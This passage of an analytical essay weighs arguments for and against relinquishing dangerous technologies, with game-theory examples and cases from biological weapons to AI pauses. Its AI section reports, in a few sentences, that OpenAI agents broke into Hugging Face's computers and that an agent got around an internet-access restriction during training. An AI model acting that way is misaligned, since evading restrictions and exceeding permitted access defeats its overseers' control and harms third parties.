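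Their historical evidence is mixed. People used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before finding practical uses for them. Cremer and Kemp say early factory owners adopted steam power while water power was still cheaper and more reliable, because they could put steam engines in towns full of poor people looking for work. These cases show that social conditions affect which technologies people adopt and when. They don't show that people can avoid a powerful technology for good, since steam power spread anyway. *No True Scotland* adds examples of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and considers the objection that such cases tell us little about the modern era. That objection is serious, because societies that barely knew of each other could differ for centuries, while modern countries watch and copy their rivals.

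The strongest answer to Cremer and Kemp comes from Milner and Solstad, who argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. If so, a government may adopt a technology it dislikes. Governments still have a choice when rivals can reassure each other, so whether adoption is inevitable depends on whether they can reach an agreement.

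Cremer and Kemp also ask why speeding up some technologies and slowing down others should be easier than banning the dangerous ones. Speeding up a technology can be easier, since one foundation can pay for a vaccine without anyone else's consent. But slowing others down requires rivals to hold back, just as a ban does, so there is no good reason to expect it to be easier.

### Whether everyone has to agree

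In the Extropy Institute essay, More wrote that the planet's six billion people "do not and will not agree" to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. He pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons, which governments had failed to prevent even though the weapons are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

More was surely right that six billion people won't agree to a halt, but a halt doesn't require all of them to agree. Only people with the necessary skill, equipment and money have to hold back, along with the governments that might support them. His nuclear example is better evidence for the other side, because more than 180 countries still have no nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts against their spread. However, nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to make. If every college biology laboratory could produce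 a deadly pathogen, far more people would have to comply.

People can also coordinate without a formal agreement. Grace observes that hardly anyone eats sand, because almost nobody would benefit from it, and that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among people who find them more beautiful than modern ones, because it would look odd. She argues that if a technology is likely to kill the people who develop it, spreading accurate information about the danger might achieve much of what a treaty would. Countries could also pass similar laws without negotiating, because they have similar reasons to be afraid.

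This works only if developers believe that the danger applies to them, and Grace's own evidence gives some reason to doubt that they do. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, yet the people surveyed were still working in the field.

Governments can agree for decades that something is dangerous without removing the danger. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, but Bostrom notes that they achieved only limited disarmament. Negotiators need time to explain why a treaty is necessary, settle its terms and set up an organisation to run it. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom warns that a new technology might not leave nearly enough time for this. Negotiating early would be safer, but governments are harder to persuade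 while the danger is still uncertain.

Joy feared an arms race over GNR as much as his critics did. He called it perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end once it begins. The Manhattan Project's scientists were at war with an enemy that threatened their civilisation, but Joy thought GNR's developers were driven by habit, money and a competitive desire for knowledge. Without a war, governments have one less reason to race, though that could change if relations between the great powers worsened.

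### What happens if only some people stop

More's next objection is that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament". He feared that a partial halt would disarm responsible people and leave the most powerful tools to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". The objection assumes that people lose their protection by stopping and lose nothing by continuing.

Both parts of this premise are doubtful. Giving up a technology disarms a country only if the technology protects it. Nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but having an engineered plague does not make anyone immune to someone else's. Those who continue may also lose a great deal. Milner and Solstad point out that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. If the few countries that invent most technology stopped, many others would soon have less to copy. More's objection is strongest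 when a hostile rival is close behind and able to finish the work alone.

Kurzweil expected a banned field to continue underground "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", which would give terrorists and other irresponsible people "a monopoly on deadly expertise". But secrecy would hinder the work, because a secret laboratory can't advertise for staff, order equipment openly, publish its results for others to check or sell a product to the public. Kurzweil also described nanotechnology as the work of myriad projects with different goals. If progress depends on thousands of open projects, a few hidden ones are unlikely to achieve as much as the open ones would have.

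A small hidden group might still make progress in a field that needs little equipment. The closer Joy is to being right that knowledge alone is enough for mass destruction, the stronger Kurzweil's objection to Joy's remedy, because a ban that only honest people obeyed would do little to stop a few skilled biologists with an ordinary laboratory.

The warning about a monopoly on expertise applies mainly to closing a field completely. Bostrom suggests narrower restrictions for biology that would keep experts at work. Some laboratories would vet and monitor their staff, and amateurs would need a licence. Governments would leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. Vaccine researchers could still order the DNA they needed, but fewer people could make a dangerous sequence in private.

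### A two-country example

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows why the same two countries might race in one situation and hold back in another. Each country chooses whether to develop a technology. A country that develops it gains 5 but adds a probability q of a disaster in which both countries lose 100. If both develop it, the probability of disaster is 2q.

The last column of the table includes an extra loss of 3 for a country that holds back alone, perhaps because it loses trade or becomes easier to threaten.

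| Outcome | q = 4% | q = 6% | q = 6%, with a loss of 3 for holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back: each gets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One develops: the developer gets | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| One develops: the other gets | −4 | −6 | −9 |
| Both develop: each gets | −3 | −7 | −7 |

At 4 percent, each country does better by developing, whatever the other does. Developing gives it 1 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −3 instead of −4 if the rival develops. Both therefore develop and end up at −3, though they would each get 0 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation More and Kurzweil seem to have had in mind.

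At 6 percent, each country does best by holding back whatever the other does, because the risk a developer adds lowers its own expected payoff by 6 and the technology is worth only 5, so neither country needs a treaty. Without the extra loss, the dilemma exists only when q is between 2.5 and 5 percent. Below 2.5 percent both countries gain even if both develop, and above 5 percent neither wants to develop.

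With the extra loss, a country does best at a q of 6 percent by matching its rival, holding back if the rival holds back and developing if the rival develops. Its choice then depends on assurance, or how confident it is that the rival will hold back. At these numbers, it should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure the rival will. If q rises to 7 percent, it needs to be only one-third sure.

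Beliefs about the danger can therefore change the game, and so can disagreement about it. Suppose one country believes that q is 4 percent and the other believes it is 6. The first will develop. The second knows this, and since it prefers −7 to −9, it develops too, even though it considers the odds terrible. If scientists from both countries agreed on a high enough estimate, they might do more good than diplomats.

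Verification can change the countries' incentives even at 4 percent. Suppose they agree to hold back, and each promises to start developing if it catches the other cheating. The promise is believable because a country that responds gets −3, which is better than the −4 it gets if it keeps holding back. A cheater gets 1 if nobody notices and −3 if its rival finds out in time to respond. Cheating then loses on average if the chance of discovery is above 25 percent, so the agreement could hold even if inspectors missed most violations.

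Grace makes a similar point about AI with three games. In her arms race, a player loses 1 by building weapons, and one who builds alone takes 10 from the other. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so nobody has a reason to build. In the third game, which falls between these two, any building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything. If only one player builds, the builder gets −1 and the other gets −10. Each gets −6 if both build and 0 if neither does. Players again want to match each other, but holding back is the better choice only for a player who is more than 80 percent sure that the other will hold back. Grace's numbers are also invented, and she uses them only to argue that the contest over AI is not obviously an arms race.

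Grace's friends reasonably replied that if the rival is going to build anyway, and there is some hope of surviving, it may be worth racing so that the side with better values wins. Grace tested this with a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one version, unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the opponent puts all its effort into speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. Putting everything into safety cuts a player's chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, but it is still the best choice in the model because it makes the opponent's AI much safer. This strategy is the best reply to More's talk of disarmament, since it requires the rival only to use the safety research, not to stop. Grace says that her models probably aren't very good and that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer.

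### Joy's plan for verification

Joy thought that verifying relinquishment would be difficult but possible. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on "an unprecedented scale", because so many companies would be using GNR in ordinary business. Inspectors would see valuable designs, so companies would need new forms of protection for their trade secrets. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to expose violations even if they suffered for it. Joy connected this with an appeal by Hans Bethe, a Manhattan Project physicist, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

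The Biological Weapons Convention was a weaker model than Joy implied, because it had no inspectors. Physical evidence is also more useful for inspecting nuclear programs than it would be for biological ones. Joy noted that radioactivity is easy to measure and that atomic tests made monitoring easier. In biology, however, a laboratory studying a vaccine can use much the same equipment as one preparing a weapon.

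Suppose, for illustration, that 10 laboratories out of 100,000 are doing forbidden work, and that an inspection flags 90 percent of the guilty ones and 1 percent of the innocent ones. Inspectors will catch 9 of the 10 but also accuse about 1,000 innocent laboratories, so fewer than one accusation in a hundred will be correct. Each false alarm leads to a closer search, in which a company may have to reveal trade secrets to people it has no reason to trust. Joy's plan needed companies to cooperate, but he did not explain how the new protections would work.

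Whistleblowers can see what inspectors miss, and they are most useful against large projects. If ten people know about a violation and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will. With a hundred people, a report is almost certain. A person working alone has no colleagues to report him, and an oath will not restrain someone who already intends mass murder. Joy's plan is therefore better suited to restraining governments and companies than the lone biologist he feared.

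In the two-country example, inspectors need to catch only one violation in four, because a government has something to lose if its rival responds. But the threat of being caught does not deter people who would destroy civilisation at any cost to themselves, so inspectors would have to stop nearly all of them in advance. That raises the question of how closely a government would have to watch everyone.

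### Whether enforcement needs tyranny

Max More wrote that rulers had limited knowledge in the past by burning books, forbidding ideas and putting science under state control. He argued that coercive enforcement would turn relinquishment from a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia". He assumed that milder controls would fail, but that depends on how many people have the necessary means. Where a dangerous project needs rare material or a machine that only a few companies make, governments can control the supply without restricting everyone else. If people could do it at home with common materials, officials would have to monitor private homes.

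Bostrom describes what that might involve in a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and audio to computers, where AI programs examine what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

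Bostrom calls this kind of surveillance preventive policing. He adds global governance because a country that refused to watch its citizens could be the source of a plague that killed billions elsewhere, and because policing individuals does not stop governments from attacking each other. In his view, effective global governance could require every state to give up a weapon and submit to inspection. He accepts that one dominant superpower could, in principle, do the same by force.

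Bostrom names several dangers of these remedies. A despotic government could use the surveillance to protect itself from rebellion. People who knew that everything was recorded might stop voicing unpopular opinions. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival country would be left to show that another way was better. He also describes a policy of imprisoning anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Near that threshold, the policy would imprison about 99 innocent people for each real attacker. He thinks the public might well support it after a few great cities had been destroyed.

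Bostrom does not say whether the protection would be worth these dangers, but he presents surveillance and global governance as a way to make continued technological development safe. This weakens More's objection considerably. If a technology can put mass destruction within anyone's reach, letting it spread may create a greater demand for surveillance than stopping it early would. Kurzweil, who wanted development to continue, also wanted computer-assisted surveillance by the police. The threat to freedom is therefore a reason to scrutinise both policies, and it can even favour an early halt that covers only a few suppliers.

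Cremer and Kemp think fear of extinction would be an ideal excuse for seizing power. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by using emergency powers to strengthen their authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowing the government to hold migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. The threat of nuclear war led to much greater secrecy and to the president alone having the power to order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found higher death tolls in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

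The study is weak evidence that the powers caused the deaths, since governments that rely on such powers may also be badly prepared. The American examples are stronger. They show that a democracy can give up some of its openness without becoming a tyranny, and that emergency measures can last a long time. The president still has sole authority over nuclear weapons more than thirty years after the Cold War ended. Anyone designing a halt would do well to set an end date for the inspectors' powers and to put the inspectors under a court or parliament that can dismiss them.

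## Cases in which dangerous technologies were given up or paused

Max More claimed that relinquishment could not work. One past success would show that it sometimes can, but not that people could give up something as useful and easy to hide as a line of biotechnology. Governments and scientists have tried to relinquish weapons they already owned and an organism that nobody has yet made.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

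On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded his decision, replaced the term "chemical and biological warfare" with two separate terms, the Chemical Warfare Program, which continued, and the Biological Research Program, which was limited to defence. Early in 1970 Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The country destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014).

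Joy called the US decision to give up biological weapons a "shining example" of relinquishment. In his account, the government realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue nations or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country would be safer without them. Nixon's advisers did worry about cheap copies, but they also thought the country would lose little, because germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and are unreliable. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The example is therefore less encouraging than Joy suggested, because the government hardly wanted the weapons it gave up and still had nuclear weapons, which were more powerful.

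No outsider checked whether the Americans had complied. In 1975 a Senate committee found that CIA employees had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite the president's order. The amount was tiny compared with the old stockpile, but the case shows that even a willing government can fail to make all its staff comply.

### The treaty and the Soviet programme that broke it

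Britain, which had also given up its germ weapons, proposed a treaty against them. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then settled the final text with the United States. Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, notes that the two powers deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. Joy admired the treaty, but it took effect without the research ban, which was the provision closest to his idea of limiting the pursuit of knowledge.

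The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but a country can't justify keeping tons of it.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ-weapons programme, which dated from 1928. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them run by a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of receiving the order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents along with the means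 of delivering them.

Other countries had one strong clue that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Thousands of people could have exposed the weapons programme sooner, but the state employed them all and could punish any of them.

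American and British officials pressed the Soviet government to close its biological weapons programme on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories to visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid was more successful, since the money to convert the Biopreparat and agricultural sites to civilian work also gave foreigners access to them.

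The U.S. State Department (2025) concluded that Russia had absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme without dismantling it and still maintains an offensive one. It also found North Korea in violation of the treaty, and said it has difficulty distinguishing Iran's permitted research from forbidden work. These accusations come from a rival and rest partly on secret intelligence, and American claims about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003 were badly wrong. In 2014, Leitenberg thought there was no way of knowing whether Russia still had an offensive programme, because three military laboratories remained closed to foreigners.

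This history gives some support to More's warning about unilateral disarmament, because one country disarmed while its main rival expanded. But Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska. The likely targets were in Europe and China, and American biological weapons would not have made people there immune. There is also little reason to think that the Soviet Union would have stopped if the United States had continued, since the Soviet programme started when no other country had one.

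The history also supports Joy's fear of copying. Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one visible in the American programme before 1969. The US Defense Department had carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets, and Soviet engineers apparently copied them. Nixon's decision stopped further American discoveries of this kind, but what the Americans had already published could still be copied.

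American agencies also undermined Nixon's announcement. From 1965 the FBI and the Army used disinformation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American germ and chemical weapons, and after November 1969 they sent messages through a double agent claiming that a secret American programme continued. Senior officials learned of this early in 1971 and ended it by mid-year. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in a book summarised by the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg himself concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The Soviet documents he obtained start in 1986 and don't settle the matter.

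The treaty banning biological weapons still has no independent inspectors for its 189 member countries, as Prior points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). Negotiators spent years on an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, and countries are now trying again. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), after a session in August 2026 they had only five negotiating days left to agree on recommendations for a 2027 conference, and had to cover seven subjects, including compliance. The lack of inspectors also makes false accusations hard to settle. From 1949 until the late 1980s, the Soviet Union accused the United States of using germ weapons, and Leitenberg says all of these accusations were fabricated.

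### The recombinant DNA moratorium

While diplomats were finishing the treaty, biologists were learning to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium.

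The letter had no legal force, yet no academic laboratory is known to have ignored it. In February 1975, after the halt had lasted about seven months, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules. The rules required stricter precautions for experiments with greater estimated danger and kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

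As a biological precaution, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain of gut bacteria that needed chemicals it could not get enough of outside the laboratory. The Foresight Institute later recommended the same principle for nanomachines, under the name "vitamin architecture".

Competition soon put pressure on the rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco, who were racing other groups to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Human insulin made by bacteria reached patients in 1982.

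Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will pause their research when they write the rules themselves and expect to resume. It is weak evidence that pausing prevents disasters, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous, and no disaster has followed in the decades since the research resumed. The organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Soviet weapons scientists were taking up molecular genetics at the time, and the organisers could not have known whether they were observing the moratorium.

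### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

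In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals when spread through the air. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop such work voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said the pause halted 21 projects and that NIH later exempted 10 of them. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began to review proposals individually, but officials sent reviewers only a handful of projects over the next several years.

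Disputes about this pause have mostly been about which research it covered. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, whether its work on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell under the pause. NIH accepted that it did not, and critics have disputed that judgement ever since. A funder can check whether it has paid for a project more easily than it can predict what an altered virus will do.

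In May 2025 President Trump signed an order promising new restrictions within months. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH appeared to be still funding risky virology. The policy was released on 28 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

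The new policy is much broader than the pause of 2014. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that it regulates research by its likely consequences, where earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens. It also restricts some research in other countries. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the policy defines dangerous work by seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, weakening the effect of vaccines, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy is less strict about AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor its use in hazardous biology but are not banning it.

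Rules based on outcomes cover pathogens that a list would miss, but they require foresight. The Australians who altered the mousepox virus didn't expect it to kill vaccinated mice, so they could have answered a questionnaire honestly and still gone ahead. Researchers must therefore keep reassessing their work as results come in, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* notes. It also says the policy may affect privately funded research. Laboratories outside the United States that take no American money can continue.

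The American Society for Microbiology and experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Neither side has a decisive example, because scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the COVID-19 pandemic, and researchers didn't need to make the virus more dangerous to design vaccines against it. Still, the policy could limit what scientists learn about how viruses evolve, and that knowledge could help people choose which vaccines to prepare before an outbreak.

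### Heritable genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to every later generation, whereas doctors can edit a sick person's genes without affecting that person's children. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society to proceed. The summit did not ask anyone to stop laboratory research on embryos.

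He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited a gene in two embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child followed in 2019. The medical benefit was slight, since doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. Chinese guidelines forbade what he did but set no penalty, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

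The case weakens Joy's hope that scientists would expose each other. He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans or the pregnancy. Some objected in private, but none raised a public alarm. The world learned of the births because journalists found his trial records and he wanted credit for the work. A clinic that wanted to keep such births secret might have succeeded, because a genetic test can reveal an edit only if somebody has a reason to look.

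Governments responded by tightening the rules. Since 2021, implanting edited embryos has been a crime in China. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable genome editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness. The health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead. Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since the three in China.

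This restraint survived one violation, despite the common fear that a ban collapses once somebody breaks it. One reason is that three edited children can't spread their edits through the population within a few years, whereas a single engineered plague could be fatal. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can also have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so they lose little by waiting. The restraint may weaken if editing starts to offer more than testing does. In 2025 investors backed American start-ups that want to develop embryo editing, and three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on using it to make children.

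### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024 the biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape much of the immune system, which recognises invaders partly by their molecular shape. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food that has no handedness, it would have few natural enemies and might spread through people, animals and plants.

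The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and large investments. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them gave up their own plans, including Adamala, who had worked towards a mirror cell.

Their proposal is close to what Joy wanted, because it came before anyone had the dangerous knowledge. It also counts against Dertouzos's doubt that people could judge inventions that don't exist. The scientists had to accept the risk that worried Szilard in Bostrom's story, because a 299-page technical report explaining the danger could also attract someone who wants to cause it. That risk was acceptable because the organism is so hard to make, but publishing would be reckless if a student could build one next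 year.

Scientists and policymakers have since discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, in June 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. Neither institution can force anyone to comply. The disagreement is now about how far short of a living mirror cell researchers should stop. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror bacteria remain far out of reach and that broad limits would hurt useful work. Mirror proteins are promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome would produce them cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

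Nobody can yet make a mirror organism, so nobody's willingness to keep this halt has been tested. Most biologists lose nothing by keeping it today. It will become harder to keep if drug makers succeed with mirror molecules and only small steps remain to making an organism.

### Artificial intelligence

People have also asked AI companies to stop, with much less success. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading company announced a pause, and Elon Musk, a prominent signatory, launched his own AI company that July. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad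 scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The proposed ban would end when those conditions were met rather than on a set date, but like the letter, the statement had no legal force.

In 2026 some companies paused parts of their work, mostly after their own systems had caused trouble. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around a restriction on internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

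These pauses show that a company can stop even while racing its competitors. But each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and outsiders largely had to rely on its account. A pledge made in advance has been less durable. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to halt development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now halt only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

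Some people inside the industry want more coordination. Employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside companies, industry agreement on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to match it. The two companies could take that step alone, but a joint slowdown would need their competitors and probably governments. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the accord he signed with six companies on 29 September is voluntary and covers internal controls and auditors.

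### What the lasting cases have in common

The restraints that have lasted required people to give up very little. Nixon kept nuclear weapons when he renounced biological ones, parents can use embryo testing instead of embryo editing, and biologists have no present use for a mirror bacterium. By contrast, an AI company that stops development gives up the product it sells. It also helped that the restraints were narrow. The pause proposed in Berg's letter covered only two kinds of experiment, and the 2015 summit on gene editing left laboratory work on embryos unrestricted.

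Halts were easier to start when few people had to be persuaded. One president could end the American weapons programme, and in 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg. But a small group can also decide to break a ban secretly, as Soviet leaders did. Violations have not been especially easy to detect in the halts that lasted. Outsiders took more than fourteen years to confirm the Soviet programme, and He Jiankui's secret came out partly because he wanted credit. Detecting violations may matter more for the safety a halt provides than for how long it lasts, since a ban that people secretly break can last for decades without protecting anyone.

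There are too few cases to measure how much each of these conditions contributed. Several of them tend to occur in the same case, and people may have chosen narrow targets because broad ones would have meant giving up too much. The cases support giving up particular designs and experiments, as Kurzweil wanted and as Joy may have meant, but not broad relinquishment, which nobody in these cases attempted.

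The list of cases is also biased, in both directions. People easily overlook abandoned technologies because there is nothing to see, which makes relinquishment seem rarer than it is. The National Security Archive notes that neither Nixon nor his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, mentioned the 1969 decision in his memoirs. If two statesmen could leave out a success this large, historians have probably missed many smaller ones, such as experiments that a cautious scientist quietly dropped.

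Secret violations make relinquishment look more successful than it is. In 1978, three years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, no violation had been confirmed, although one of its sponsors was running dozens of illegal sites. A clean record of a few months or years is therefore weak evidence where cheating is easy to hide, and the American policy of July 2026 is too recent to have even that. For the same reason, the table's column of known breaches gives only a minimum.

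| Case | What people gave up | Who held back | How long | Who checked | Known breaches | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Offensive weapons | One government | Since 1969 | No outsider | The CIA kept some toxin | Destruction of the stockpile; the treaty |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Weapons, but not research | 189 countries today | Since 1975 | No independent body | The Soviet programme; US accusations against Russia and North Korea | Talks on verification still under way |
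| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | Molecular biologists | About seven months | Fellow scientists | None in academic laboratories | Safety rules, then bacterial insulin |
| US gain-of-function pause | New federal money for some work on three kinds of virus | Funders and grant holders | 2014 to 2017 | The funding agencies | None clear; a dispute over Wuhan | Review of individual projects |
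| US gain-of-function policy | Federal support for seven kinds of outcome | Funders and grant holders | Since July 2026 | Funders and independent reviewers | None yet | Objections from microbiologists |
| Heritable genome editing | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Scientists and most countries with a policy | Since 2015 | National authorities | Three children in China | Prison for He Jiankui; stricter Chinese law |
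| Mirror bacteria | An organism nobody can yet make | Scientists in the field | Since 2024, until evidence of safety | Nobody formally | None | A UNESCO committee's call for a moratorium |
| AI pause letter | Nothing; it asked for a six-month halt in training | No leading company | Never began | Nobody | Does not apply | Continued training of larger models |
| AI company pauses | Some training | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Weeks, or until new safeguards | Mostly the companies themselves | None known | Calls for a coordinated slowdown; US refusal |

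## Improving human beings as the remedy

Transhumanists propose to improve people's character and judgment, which treaties, vaccines and design rules leave unchanged. If technology is dangerous because some of its users are foolish or malicious, making people wiser and kinder would reduce the danger at its source. It might even help against unforeseen dangers, which a list of banned experiments cannot do.

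### More's two proposals

Max More wanted people to refine their own emotions. In the Extropy Institute essay, he blamed genes for much of human irrationality and destructiveness. He asked for more research into how the brain produces feelings and motives, which people could use to "debug human nature". He thought cognitive science had ignored emotions until very recently. He accepted that power can corrupt, but he expected people who could alter their own psychology to avoid being corrupted.

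This would help a person who already wants to be better. A dictator who enjoys power has no reason to remove that enjoyment and might prefer to remove his soldiers' pity. Tools for altering emotions are therefore dual-use too, and More did not discuss who would control them.

His other proposal was that humans merge with intelligent machines before the machines became rivals. He described this with a business slogan, "embrace and extend", for companies that adopt a new invention instead of trying to suppress it, and named Microsoft as an example. However, an Intel executive had testified at Microsoft's antitrust trial in 1998 that a Microsoft manager's version of the slogan ended with "extinguish".

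Merging removes the rivalry only if every powerful machine is part of somebody's mind. A person with a brain implant could still share the world with a fully nonhuman machine, built by someone who disliked More's plan. Merging could also create a rivalry between people who merge and people who don't. Verdoux quotes an imaginary dialogue in which Kurzweil warns Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, that if he stays biological he "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

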